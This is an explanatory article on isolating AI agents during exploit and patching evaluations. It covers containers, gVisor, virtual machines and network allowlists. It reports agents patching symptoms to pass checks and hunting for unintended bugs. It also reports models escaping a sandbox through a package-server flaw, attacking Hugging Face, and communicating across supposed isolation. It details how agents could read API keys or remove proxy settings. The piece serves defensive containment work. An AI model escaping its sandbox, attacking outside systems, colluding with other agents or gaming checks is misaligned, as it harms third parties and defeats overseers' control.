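# Sandboxes for AI agents on exploit and patching tasks: isolation, resource limits and cost

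## What happens when an AI agent is given an exploit or patching task?

In an exploit task, an AI system tries to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack on a copy of that program. In a patching task, it tries to repair the flaw in the source code. AI companies and university researchers use both tasks to measure how good language models have become at security work.

Evaluators give the AI agent real software with a documented vulnerability, such as an old version of a video decoder or browser component. The agent compiles the software, feeds it inputs, watches it crash and tries again. "Live" execution means only that the agent runs the software, rather than just reading code and answering questions about it. The intended targets are the evaluators' own copies, not systems in use.

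An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command as text, receives the result and generates the next command. A program called the harness runs the loop by calling the model, passing on its commands and recording the results. The commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment on a physical or cloud machine called the host. Most sandboxes described here are containers, which are groups of processes that have their own view of files and the network but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Others are virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own kernels.

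The harness often stays outside the sandbox. Inspect is an evaluation framework from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. With the *Inspect Sandboxes* package, each attempt runs in a cloud provider's sandbox while the Inspect process runs on the researcher's own machine. This separation matters because the agent's commands are untrusted code that nobody reviews before it runs.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Anthropic calls this a "trial" in its engineering guidance on agent evaluations and recommends several per task because a model's outputs vary between attempts. A grader, either code or a second model, determines whether the run succeeded. The target is the vulnerable program or system. Agents usually also receive a proof-of-concept (PoC) input, which triggers the vulnerability, typically causing a crash, but does not carry out an attack.

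### A patching run

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 213 patching tasks drawn from past vulnerabilities in 32 open-source C and C++ projects. Programs in these languages manage memory by hand, and a mistake can make them read or write where they should not. Such errors often go unnoticed because the program carries on with bad data. A sanitizer makes them visible through checks that the compiler builds into the program. When a check fails, the program stops and prints a report with the type of error and the crash stack, which is the chain of function calls in progress at that moment.

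The run starts in a container that holds the project's source code, the tools to build it and the proof-of-concept input (PoC). The agent's prompt contains the sanitizer report and the locations of the code and the PoC. The agent is instructed to find the root cause, edit the source files directly instead of describing a fix, and leave unrelated code and tests alone. It can check its work with two commands, one that compiles the program and one that runs it on the PoC. Shen and colleagues switch off web search and browsing because the historical fix for most of these bugs is public.

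The work then looks much like ordinary debugging. The agent reads the report, opens the files it mentions, changes some lines, compiles and runs the PoC. If the sanitizer still reports an error, the agent revises the code. The run ends when the agent considers the job done or has used up its budget, which here is $5 per task for most agents.

However, a patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug that caused it. Shen and colleagues trace a case from SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark, in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. In mruby, a compiler translates Ruby code into bytecode, which an interpreter then executes. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. In one case, it compared the number of positional arguments with 14 instead of 13, so it left the arguments unpacked. The interpreter counted 15 arguments, expected an array and read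 memory out of bounds. The sanitizer report showed a crash in the interpreter, although the bug was in the compiler.

An agent given an mruby bug added a type check at the point of the crash, whereas the mruby developers corrected the packing condition. The agent's patch stopped the PoC from crashing, but the compiler still produced malformed bytecode, and a similar assignment to an array could still cause the out-of-bounds read.

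This sort of shortcut shaped the design of PatchBench. In 92 SEC-bench tasks, the developers' fix lay outside the crash stack. In 64% of these, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash by changing a function on the stack instead. Shen and colleagues therefore kept only vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the crash stack, so that an agent cannot find the place to repair from the report alone.

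Agents may also reproduce fixes they have memorised, because old bugs and their fixes are probably in the models' training data. About a quarter of the agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' own. To reduce this risk, PatchBench moves each bug into the newest version of the project where it can still be inserted, rewrites the surrounding code (by renaming variables and restructuring loops, for instance) and uses a reference repair curated by hand. Across the three agents rechecked, the share of suspiciously similar patches fell to 1.4% or less. Similarity does not prove memorisation, since two programmers can write the same two-line check independently, but a drop this large is hard to explain otherwise.

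After the run, the grader checks the patched program against more crashing inputs, harmless inputs and the project's own tests. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks and passed the full set of checks in 59.2%.

### An exploit run

An exploit run starts with much the same materials as a patching run, but the agent has to exploit the vulnerability instead of fixing it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers had already fixed. University researchers worked on the project with staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The public version is slightly smaller, with 869 tasks in release 1.0 by Huang's count.

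The agent receives the source code and build scripts, the PoC, a description of the bug, the compiled program and the script that launches it. By default, the evaluators withhold the patch because it would point to the root cause. They can adjust the difficulty by changing which inputs they provide. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* treats these inputs as one of the basic parts of any cybersecurity evaluation, along with the sandboxed target.

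ExploitGym runs the target separately from the container where the agent works. In its own container, the agent can analyze the program, rebuild it and test ideas. It attacks the target over an internal network, through the program's normal entry point, and can try as often as its time allows. Failed attempts tend to crash the program or corrupt its state, so the agent can ask a controller server to restore the target to a clean state.

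The target environment also contains the flag, a new secret string that the system generates and stores where no legitimate request can reach it. To read the flag, the agent must run code with privileges it should not have. Submitting the correct string is therefore strong evidence of a real break-in, and a grader can check it automatically. The setup varies with the type of software.

| Type of target | Tasks | How the target runs | Where the flag is |
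|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs ("userspace"), from 161 projects such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL | 520 | In its own container, under an account with few rights | Behind a helper program that runs with administrator rights |
| V8, the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers | 185 | As a standalone program in a container, with its built-in shortcuts for reading files removed | Behind a similar helper |
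| The Linux kernel | 193 | In a virtual machine created for each connection | On a disk device that opens only to an administrator of the whole virtual machine |

The sanitizer is useful in a patching run but must be removed for an exploit task, because it stops a program at the first memory error, before an exploit could achieve anything. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt the userspace programs without it. This also matters for containment, because the ExploitGym target keeps running after an error and a successful agent takes control of it, whereas a patching agent mostly handles a program that halts. The evaluators can also turn standard defences on or off, such as the random placement of a program's memory. These defences were off in the main experiments.

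Each run had a two-hour limit. Across the whole benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 70 minutes and 375 model calls per task, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 102 minutes and 289 calls. That is too many calls for a person to approve each step as it happens.

A run counted as a success only if the agent captured the flag and a second agent, after reading the record of the run, judged that the exploit used the intended vulnerability. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted.

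### Why these tasks are harder to contain than ordinary coding

An agent adding a feature to a web application compiles code and runs tests, and evaluators can often confine it tightly without spoiling the task. Security tasks require looser confinement because the agent does many things that a cautious administrator would forbid untrusted code to do. It uses debuggers, which read and change the memory of other running processes. It runs programs that crash by design, and it may need to install packages to build old software. Some ExploitGym agents also started fuzzing on their own initiative, which means running a program on many machine-generated inputs to find a crash.

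A container relies on the host's Linux kernel for isolation, which is a problem when the task is to attack a Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues run these targets in virtual machines, so the kernel under attack is separate from the host's.

In most settings a security team would treat an attempted exploit as an alarm, but in an exploit task it is the expected behaviour, so monitoring has to distinguish attacks on the intended target from attacks on anything else. The model providers' safeguards are of little help because they would spoil the measurement. The main ExploitGym experiments ran with the providers' safety filters disabled, under access programmes for approved researchers. When OpenAI's default filters were switched back on, they stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases and prevented any progress towards an exploit in the rest. Evaluators must therefore disable such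 filters to measure what a model can do, and the sandbox has to make up for the lost protection.

Capable agents also look for bugs other than the one they were given. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the university centre behind ExploitGym, describes agents that did this after judging the given bug unusable. If the new bug is in the target, the evaluators only lose a data point. But an agent told to obtain a secret string has no technical reason to prefer a flaw in the target over one in the proxy, the package server or the harness. Some tasks may also have no legitimate solution, because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task.

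In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a package server. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents fully from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident.

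Patching tasks carry less of this risk than exploit tasks, since nobody asks the agent to break into anything, but they still involve running untrusted commands and programs that crash. A more likely problem is that the agent finds the published fix instead of working one out.

### What the sandbox has to protect

AISI sorts isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the barrier around the host, and the network. These axes are useful for describing where the limits are, but judging whether the limits are sufficient also requires considering four things that could be harmed.

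A sandbox should first protect the host, because code that escapes onto it may be able to read stored credentials, alter the records of a run or switch off the other limits. It should also protect outside parties, the people and companies whose systems the agent could reach over a network and who never agreed to take part. The Score is less valid if an agent looks up an answer, gets the flag by an unintended route or fails for a reason unrelated to skill, such as a missing package. Other runs on the same machine also need protection, because one runaway compilation could slow or crash them. Wang and colleagues give each agent 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and one of their machines has 96 virtual processors, enough for 24 agents before counting the targets.

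| Limit | What it mainly protects | How it does so |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine boundary, accounts with few rights | Host, other runs | Keeps the agent's code away from the host's files and from its neighbours |
| Allowlist for egress (a list of the only destinations that traffic leaving the sandbox may reach) | Outside parties, score | Blocks attacks on other systems and searches for published answers |
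| No web search or browsing tools | Score | Removes an easy route to the historical fix |
| Separate target with a fresh flag | Score | Keeps the secret out of the container where the agent has free rein |
| Quotas on memory and processor time | Other runs, score | Stops one agent from starving the others and gives each the same conditions |

Several limits serve two purposes. Wang and colleagues say they restrict network access for security and to prevent cheating through web search, and set quotas for fairness between runs and reproducibility.

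The protections can also conflict. ExploitGym's allowlist admits the package servers for Ubuntu and Python and the downloads needed to build V8, because without them agents would fail for lack of tools and the score would not measure their ability. But each permitted destination is also a possible way out of the sandbox. Similarly, a memory quota low enough to fit many runs on one machine may stop a large compilation partway, and the grader would record that as the agent's failure.

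## What separates the agent's code from the host machine?

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The kernel can access every file and all the memory on the machine, so a flaw in how it handles one system call can give an ordinary program control of the host. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) describes a container's access to the Linux kernel as its attack surface. A smaller attack surface gives an attacker fewer places to find a flaw.

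Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls. In a container, the host's kernel handles them. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, runs an ordinary program between the agent's code and the host's kernel, and that program does the work of a kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the agent's code reaches the host only through simulated hardware.

### Containers

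Docker and similar tools build a container from several features of the Linux kernel. NCC Group, a security consultancy, lists namespaces, control groups, reduced administrator rights and mandatory access control (rules that even an administrator's programs must follow). Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the agent's code can use, and the other features determine what it can see and do.

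Namespaces give a process in a container its own process list, file tree and network interfaces, and the process normally cannot address anything outside them. A user namespace separates accounts in the same way, so root, the administrator account inside the container, can map to an account with no special rights on the host. Docker's documentation, which the security firm iVision quotes, recommends running a container's programs without root and using this mapping for programs that need root.

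Linux divides root's powers into a few dozen permissions called capabilities, such as those for loading code into the kernel or changing network settings. A container normally receives only some of them, which limits what root can do inside it.

Seccomp-bpf is a filter that limits which system calls a process may make and which arguments it may pass. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, consider it the most important security boundary in a container. They report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, plus 52 kinds of device request, to run without problems. A strict filter therefore breaks software, while one loose enough for a normal Linux system leaves much of the kernel exposed.

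To escape a container, an attacker therefore needs a flaw in one of the permitted system calls, or a setting that grants the container more access than the evaluators intended. This protection is weaker, but containers start in milliseconds and add very little overhead.

Security tasks make it hard to keep a container strict. Xebia, a consultancy, gives an example of a tightly restricted container with a read-only file system, no capabilities, a system-call filter, 256 MB of memory and at most 100 processes. Its temporary directory holds 64 MB, and no program can run from there. These settings might suit a small web service, but an agent repairing a video decoder could hardly compile the decoder under them, let alone run it. The container also prevents programs from gaining new privileges. On an ExploitGym target, the helper program that reads the flag has to gain root's rights when an ordinary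 account starts it. This setting would disable the helper, so a successful exploit would look like a failure.

Docker's standard filter interferes with debuggers and fuzzers. It blocks the system call that the debugger gdb uses to have a program loaded at the same addresses each time, and the one that some fuzzers use to read the processor's performance counters. Evaluators can permit these calls individually instead of switching the filter off, but each one they permit exposes more of the kernel. These calls also tend to be ones that few programs use. Agache and colleagues think it reasonable to believe that such calls contain more bugs, and they cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code.

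### gVisor

gVisor looks like a container to the software inside it, but the host's kernel no longer handles that software's system calls. Its main component, the Sentry, has its own implementation of system calls, memory management and threads. When the agent's program makes a system call, gVisor redirects it to the Sentry, which does the work and returns the result. The Sentry makes some host calls to support its own operation, but gVisor does not let the agent's program control which ones.

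When the agent's program tries to read a source file, the request goes to the Sentry. In gVisor's stricter configuration, the Sentry cannot open files on the host, so it sends a request to the Gofer, a companion process that has slightly more rights and manages the container's files. The Gofer opens the file and returns a handle, which the Sentry uses to read the contents.

wenboshen (2018), in *Gvisor inside*, found that the Sentry could make 55 different system calls to the host. The number will have changed since, but the design has not. gVisor's *Security Model* still describes a minimal set, mostly for timers, synchronization and files that are already open.

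The sandbox still shares the host's kernel, but the Sentry can make only a few calls to it. An attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the host kernel that those calls can reach. The developers write the Sentry entirely in Go, which manages memory automatically, whereas most kernels are written in C. A bug in the Linux version of a system call is therefore unlikely to exist in the Sentry's version too. gVisor offers little protection against attacks on the processor itself, such as using timing to infer another workload's data, and relies on the host's defences against them.

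gVisor has no guest operating system to boot and does not set aside a fixed block of memory for one. However, moving in and out of the sandbox is relatively expensive, so programs that make many system calls run more slowly. Compiling a large project means opening thousands of small files, which is probably close to the worst case.

gVisor's other drawback is limited compatibility. The Sentry has to implement every kernel feature that a program uses, and gVisor's developers deliberately leave out specialised ones, such as the private controls of particular file systems and network devices. A debugger or fuzzer that relies on one of these will fail even though no filter forbids it. gVisor is also unsuitable for kernel exploitation tasks, because the agent would be attacking the Sentry instead of Linux.

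### Virtual machines and microVMs

In a virtual machine, the agent's programs make system calls to a guest kernel, which works with virtual disks and network cards. On the host, a hypervisor uses the processor's virtualization features to isolate the guest. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. A virtual machine monitor, such as the widely used QEMU, is an ordinary program, also on the host, that imitates the disks and network cards.

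This arrangement removes the container's trade-off between security and compatibility. Agache and colleagues explain that the host already treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so the guest can offer every kernel feature without changing the threat. Debuggers and fuzzers therefore work inside the guest.

The guest still shares the physical hardware, KVM and the monitor with the host. An attacker first needs control of the guest kernel, which may be easy if the agent already has root there. The attacker then has to find a flaw in KVM or in the monitor's device emulation, and get past any restrictions on the monitor. gVisor's developers point out that the monitor often runs without restrictions, and that emulating a device can take more complex code than handling a simple system call. They argue that virtualization hardware alone does not make a system more secure. gVisor competes with virtual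 machines, but the size of QEMU supports their view.

Firecracker keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with a much smaller monitor, which runs stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs. Amazon built it for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for many customers on the same servers.

| | Firecracker | QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the code | About 50,000 lines | More than 1.4 million lines |
| Imitated devices | Network, disk, serial port and part of a keyboard controller | More than 40, including USB, video and audio |
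| Extra memory per virtual machine | About 3 MB | About 131 MB |
| Network speed into the virtual machine, one connection | 15.6 Gb/s | 23.8 Gb/s |

These figures come from Agache and colleagues, who tested both monitors on the same type of server in 2020. Firecracker also starts inside a wrapper called the jailer, which gives it an almost empty file system, drops its privileges and allows it only 24 system calls, whereas QEMU can need up to 270. An attacker who took over Firecracker would still be confined by the jailer's restrictions.

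A Firecracker microVM starts running application code in less than 125 milliseconds, while typical virtual machines take seconds. Much of the difference comes from the guest kernel. In tests, Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start than a minimal one.

Speed and memory matter much less in security evaluations than they did to Amazon, which runs thousands of microVMs on a server. An ExploitGym agent has 8 GB of memory, so QEMU's 131 MB adds less than 2%. A few seconds of boot time matter little in a run that averages more than an hour. A microVM's smaller attack surface is the better reason for evaluators to choose it.

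Disk speed could matter more. The tested version of Firecracker handled about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, which would slow a large build. Agache and colleagues expected to fix this, so evaluators should measure the current version rather than rely on the old figure.

Both monitors use KVM, which needs the processor's virtualization features. A rented cloud machine is usually a virtual machine already, so starting another inside it requires nested virtualization, which not every provider or machine type offers. Amazon avoids this by running Lambda's microVMs on bare-metal servers, which are not themselves virtual machines. QEMU can also simulate the processor entirely in software, but this is much slower.

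### A container inside a virtual machine

Evaluators can also put the agent's container inside a virtual machine. The container packages the task's tools and files, and the virtual machine protects the host. An attacker has to break out of the container and then out of the virtual machine to reach the host. The total overhead is roughly that of the virtual machine, since the container adds so little.

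If the container runs inside a virtual machine, it doesn't have to be the main defence, so evaluators can loosen its system-call filter for debuggers and fuzzers without exposing the host's kernel. However, containers in the same virtual machine share its guest kernel, so an agent that escapes its container could tamper with other runs there. Giving each run its own virtual machine avoids this.

Amazon used a similar combination before it built Firecracker. Each Lambda function ran in a container, and each customer's containers ran in a separate virtual machine. Agache and colleagues disliked the containers' compatibility problems and had trouble packing work efficiently into fixed-size virtual machines. Neither problem is serious for an evaluation that can relax the container's filter and gives every run the same memory.

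The University of Cambridge describes a current version of the idea for everyday coding agents, in which each agent works in a microVM with its own copy of the Docker service, so it can build and start containers without touching the host's. The agent can see the project's files but not the host's other files, processes or, by default, secrets. This also suits security tasks, many of which require the agent to start a vulnerable service in a container of its own.

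### When the target is a kernel

ExploitGym uses QEMU and KVM to start a virtual machine for each connection to a Linux kernel target. Inside the virtual machine, the agent's process runs in a second sandbox, nsjail, which restricts it with namespaces and reduced capabilities, much like a container. The agent has to exploit the kernel to escape these restrictions and reach the flag.

A failed kernel exploit often crashes the whole system. When each connection starts a new guest machine, the crash affects only that guest, and the next connection gets a clean one. Boot time matters more for kernel exploit tasks than for others, since an agent may connect many times in one run.

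User namespaces protect a host by mapping a container's root user to an ordinary account on the host, but a process that can create its own user namespace gains extra rights inside it and can reach more of the kernel's code. Wang and colleagues therefore treat access to user namespaces as a defence setting that they can switch on or off.

Firecracker would be a poor fit for many kernel tasks because it cannot boot arbitrary kernels or emulate older hardware, and it would need significant changes to run Windows. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces KEX-bench, which includes both Windows and Linux kernels, so its targets need a more general virtual machine monitor. QEMU makes the experiment possible because it emulates many devices, though this also weakens its security.

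Software simulation is a poor substitute where nested virtualization is missing. Wang and colleagues note that many kernel vulnerabilities depend on two operations happening in the wrong order. A simulated processor changes the timing, so an exploit that works on real hardware might fail in simulation, or the reverse, and the agent's score would partly reflect the simulator's timing.

ExploitGym puts a virtual machine around the target, but the agent develops its exploit in a separate container, which shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. If the agent tests a kernel exploit there, it attacks that machine's kernel, even if it doesn't intend to. Evaluators should therefore also put the agent's workspace in a virtual machine with a fully patched kernel.

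### How Inspect connects the agent to its sandbox

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, combines several of these layers in one framework. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the agent's commands in, so the credentials for calling the model and the records of the run can stay outside it.

Evaluators can undo this separation by accident. According to AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation, even when an evaluation has a sandbox, only the work that a tool sends through Inspect's sandbox interface runs inside it. If a researcher writes a custom tool that executes the agent's code directly, that code runs with Inspect on the researcher's machine.

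An agent might also escape through the output its sandbox sends back. AISI expects that agents may one day try to use this output to attack Inspect's own Python code, and is considering defences.

The original toolkit has three plugins. Docker Compose runs a group of containers, such as an attacker and a victim, and is the easiest way to start. The Kubernetes plugin handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. Kubernetes mainly manages where containers run, and the strength of the boundary depends on the container runtime, which can be gVisor. The Proxmox plugin provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Inspect now has further options, including cloud sandboxes and a "local" setting that provides no isolation. AISI says in its developer guide that "local" is only for evaluations already running inside another sandbox.

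AISI's protocol for choosing among these setups treats restrictions on tools, the host and the network separately. An exploit task requires broad access to tools because the agent has to run code and debuggers, so the host and network restrictions have to be stronger. Both are needed because an agent in a virtual machine could still reach other people's systems over an open network, and an agent on a closed network could still attack the host's kernel if it has direct access to it. AISI intends the protocol to help the senior person responsible for the risk and the technical lead decide case by case.

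### Do these boundaries hold?

People disagree about whether a container counts as a security boundary. Xebia calls it a mistake to treat a container as a hard boundary. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, says that containers are generally weaker than virtual machines because a kernel usually has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor. Gravi (2026), in *Containers Are a Security Boundary (some assembly required)*, accepts that containers are weaker and notes that past flaws have affected even correctly configured ones. But he objects that people who dismiss containers rarely say what they are comparing them with. His objection is fair, since a container is far better than running the agent's commands directly on the host. For an exploit task, though, the comparison that matters is with a virtual machine.

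The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on containers in February 2024. According to LexisNexis (2024), it explains how businesses can build and run containers securely, include only trusted software and protect the data that containers can reach, and what to expect from cloud providers. This advice suits a company running its own applications, but an exploit task can't include only trusted software, because the target is deliberately vulnerable and the agent writes new programs throughout the run. Evaluators who follow the rest of the guidance still need a boundary that works when the software inside is hostile.

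ExploitGym shows that models from the first half of 2026 could sometimes use a bug in a shared kernel to break out of container-like restrictions. GPT-5.5 did so on 22 of the 193 kernel tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 12. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard kernel defences on, the numbers fell to 8 and 3. The bugs were already known, and the agents received an input that triggered each one, so the results do not predict success against a patched host.

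AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported in March 2026 that frontier models in its tests frequently broke out of weakly configured containers when told to try. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes an account of an experiment in which an OpenAI model called GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of an ordinary virtual machine.

AISI's models did not solve its hardest scenarios, but newer models may do better. The virtual machine result comes from one experimenter's account, so it is weaker evidence than a benchmark, but it is enough to show that an off-the-shelf virtual machine does not guarantee isolation. Neither result shows that the layers are useless, and both suggest ways to strengthen them.

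**A smaller attack surface.** According to the experimenter's account, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the same agent also attacked Firecracker. It froze the machine but did not escape, although the experimenter thought it might have with more time. This result is consistent with the idea that emulating fewer devices leaves fewer flaws to find, but a single trial cannot establish it. A frozen host also ends every other run on it. With any virtual machine monitor, evaluators can remove devices that the task does not use, such as a display.

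By default, Inspect blocks containers from writing to the host's directories, because an agent with that access could change the settings of later runs. AISI warns that privileged containers, shared hardware devices and access to Docker's control interface can still expose the host despite these checks. Running the agent without root is not enough either, since a capable model may obtain root inside its container.

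**Timely patching.** Every successful breakout in AISI's tests used a vulnerability that was already public, so up-to-date software might have stopped many of them, though not those that relied on poor settings. Patching is easy to neglect in this work because the target has to stay old and vulnerable, and evaluators freeze the versions of their container images to keep results comparable. The host, the hypervisor and the container software should still be kept up to date. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features it needs, but not that it has the latest security fixes, so evaluators have to check for those themselves.

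A sandbox can put several layers between the agent's code and the host. When AISI tested container escapes, it placed each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so that an agent that escaped would still be isolated from real infrastructure. Firecracker's jailer and gVisor's restrictions on the Sentry likewise add a second barrier in case the first fails. Layers work best when they depend on different code. A second container on the same kernel adds little protection, because one kernel flaw could defeat both.

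**Disposable hosts.** Amazon deletes each Lambda environment after at most 12 hours. To patch a host, it replaces the entire system image instead of updating individual packages, then checks that every machine has the change. Evaluators can discard the virtual machine after each run. This limits how long an intruder can stay and what is left to find, but it does not prevent an escape. A disposable host should also hold no valuable credentials, because an attacker can copy them in a moment.

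### Choosing a layer for three tasks

To patch a C library, the agent needs a compiler, the source code and a way to run the crashing input. A container inside a microVM is a good choice, with a new microVM for each run. Most of the work uses ordinary system calls, so the container can keep a fairly strict system-call filter, loosened only for the debugger. If the cloud provider does not offer nested virtualization, gVisor is a reasonable alternative because it can run without virtualization hardware. The evaluators should first build the library with the developers' fix and run its tests under gVisor, so that a missing feature or a slow build does not count against the agent.

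When the task is to exploit a web application, the agent and the application need separate containers, so that the agent has to attack through the application's normal interface. A database or other service can have a third. A successful exploit may let the agent run code in the application's container, so that container must be isolated from the host as strongly as the agent's own. All the containers for one run can share a microVM, connected by an internal network. gVisor would also work for many applications. The application needs no unusual system calls, so its system-call filter can be strict, while the agent's container can allow more tools. A plain container on a shared host would be cheaper, but the task rewards the agent for breaking into systems, and a configuration error could expose every other run on the machine.

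**Exploiting a kernel.** The target needs a full virtual machine so that the evaluators can boot the exact vulnerable kernel with the right settings and hardware. Starting a fresh machine for each connection, as in ExploitGym, provides a clean target after every crash. The agent's workspace should be in a second virtual machine with a patched kernel, since the agent may test its exploits there. Both can run on a bare-metal server, which avoids nested virtualization. The server should run no other studies and hold only the credentials the run requires, and the evaluators should wipe it afterwards. This is the most expensive of the three setups, but the agent is asked to defeat the kind of software that separates containers, and the models best at this are the most likely to break through a weaker boundary.

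## What network access does the agent get, and how is it limited?

A virtual machine doesn't limit what the agent can reach over a network, so evaluators have to set those limits separately. A run may need a network to download packages, to reach a target in another container or to call the language model. None of these requires general internet access.

### The call to the model

When the harness runs outside the sandbox, as in Inspect, the agent's code needs no route to the model provider.

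Many evaluators use ready-made coding agents, such as Claude Code or Codex. These programs contain their own loop for calling the model and often run in the same container as the agent's commands. When they do, the container needs some connection to the model. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup to measure how well agents find vulnerabilities in 13 Android applications.

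A sandbox can allow connections only to the model provider. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark in which agents forecast world events from dated news articles, does this, so commands such as curl cannot reach any other address. However, the program in the sandbox normally holds the evaluators' API key for the provider, and the agent's commands may be able to read it.

SplitBench, a framework for running existing coding benchmarks with grading that is harder to manipulate, avoids this with a relay (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026, *Who Grades the Agent?*). The agent's program sends each model request to the relay, which adds the key and forwards the request, so the agent never holds the key.

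By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model's output, because a provider's service often includes other features that an agent could misuse. It may offer file storage, where one run could leave data for another. It may also offer web search that runs on the provider's own computers, where a firewall around the sandbox can't block it. In MobileCybench, the models' built-in search bypassed the benchmark's proxy, so Zhang and colleagues had to check the run records for its use. It's safer to disable such tools in the model request.

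### From no network to open internet

The table lists the main designs from strictest to loosest. Evaluators often combine them, for example by connecting the agent to a target on a private network and to a package mirror.

| Network access | Where the limit is enforced | Can the agent's processes change it? | What it breaks in a build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The host gives the sandbox no outside connection | Not without escaping the sandbox | Every download |
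| Private network with only the target | The host's virtual network has no route out | No, but an agent that takes over the target can use the target's connections | Every download |
| Internal package mirror | Network rules on the host, plus the choice of packages on the mirror | Not the rules, but the agent can attack the mirror | Packages the mirror lacks, and scripts that download from elsewhere |
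| Proxy that checks each request | The proxy, plus a network rule that blocks every way around it | Not if both are outside the sandbox | Tools that ignore the proxy or reject its certificate |
| Allowlist of addresses or domains | A firewall or a simpler proxy | Not if it is outside the sandbox | Downloads that redirect to an unlisted domain |
| Open internet with logging | Nowhere, since the log only records traffic | There is no limit to change | Nothing |

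With no network, the container image has to include everything the agent needs. This can be a small burden for some tasks. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), coding agents worked on SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The researchers left the network open so that the agents could install packages, but none tried to. Agents that build old software or develop exploits may need more tools.

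A private network suits exploit tasks. In ExploitGym, the agent can reach only Docker's internal network by default, and other connections go through a proxy with a short allowlist. The target's container needs the same limits, because an agent that succeeds takes control of that container. The controller server should accept only requests to reset the target.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes that send package requests to internal mirrors (servers that hold copies of packages from public registries) or to selected snapshots (copies of a registry at one moment). A snapshot gives every run the same package versions. It can also exclude later releases, which matters in patching tasks because a newer version of the vulnerable project may contain the fix.

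According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI agents, an agent that can reach the public Go package server can get any later commit of its task's repository. Blocking the repository's original name isn't enough, because copies under other owners' names carry the same version tags.

The *Avalon-M1* proxy can filter traffic more finely than a list of domains because it reads each request. A policy is an ordered list of rules that allow or deny a host, a path on that host or a type of request. The proxy then applies ready-made rules for common package registries and denies everything else. In machine-learning tasks, for example, agents can download Python packages and trained models, but not datasets from the Hugging Face Hub.

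Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy like this has to decrypt it first. The software in the sandbox must therefore trust a certificate authority that the evaluators control. The Beam engineers add theirs to the operating system's list of trusted authorities and to the separate lists that some programming languages use, and configure common package managers to use it. An old build tool with its own list may still reject the connection. The proxy also becomes a more attractive target, because it handles the contents of every connection unencrypted.

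SplitBench's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and checks only where each connection is going. This is simpler, but Houlamy and colleagues point out that allowing a domain gives the agent access to everything on that service. If a build needs one library from a code-hosting site, the agent can also read the published fix there.

Each SplitBench task has its own list of permitted domains. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in restricted environments, applies one list of 205 domains to every task. It adapts the default list from the web version of Claude Code and adds no domains for particular tasks. A single list takes less work and treats all tasks alike, but it permits many services that a given task doesn't need. For exploit tasks, the shorter per-task lists are worth the effort because the agent could attack any permitted service.

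A firewall can also filter by IP address, without a proxy. This works well for a few fixed machines, such as the target and a mirror, but badly for public websites, because their addresses change and are often shared by unrelated sites.

With an open network, evaluators can check afterwards what the agent looked up and discard the affected runs, but they can't undo an attack on someone else's system. The agent's transcript is also an incomplete log. Zhang and colleagues had transcripts for only 114 of the 124 runs with a working exploit, so their counts of web lookups are minimums. The Beam system records requests at a shared network exit and attributes each to a sandbox, so its log doesn't depend on the agent's program.

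### Where the limit has to be enforced

The weakest way to limit network access is to tell the agent not to use it. In the SAT experiments, the researchers disabled Codex's web search tool and told the agents not to use the internet, then checked whether they had complied. They had allowed open access in pilot runs, but found it almost impossible to stop agents from inadvertently finding information about the test problems, which were public. In hindsight, they would have preferred to isolate the sandbox fully.

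A proxy setting alone is a weak limit because the agent can remove it. Programs usually find the proxy through environment variables, which are settings that each process inherits from the one that started it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, notes that the model can see and remove these variables. A program without them connects directly if the sandbox still has a route to the internet. The Arctic-SWE sandboxes therefore block all direct outbound traffic at the network layer, except for a tunnel to the system that trains the model and a package proxy that requires authentication, so an agent that removes the proxy setting loses its connection.

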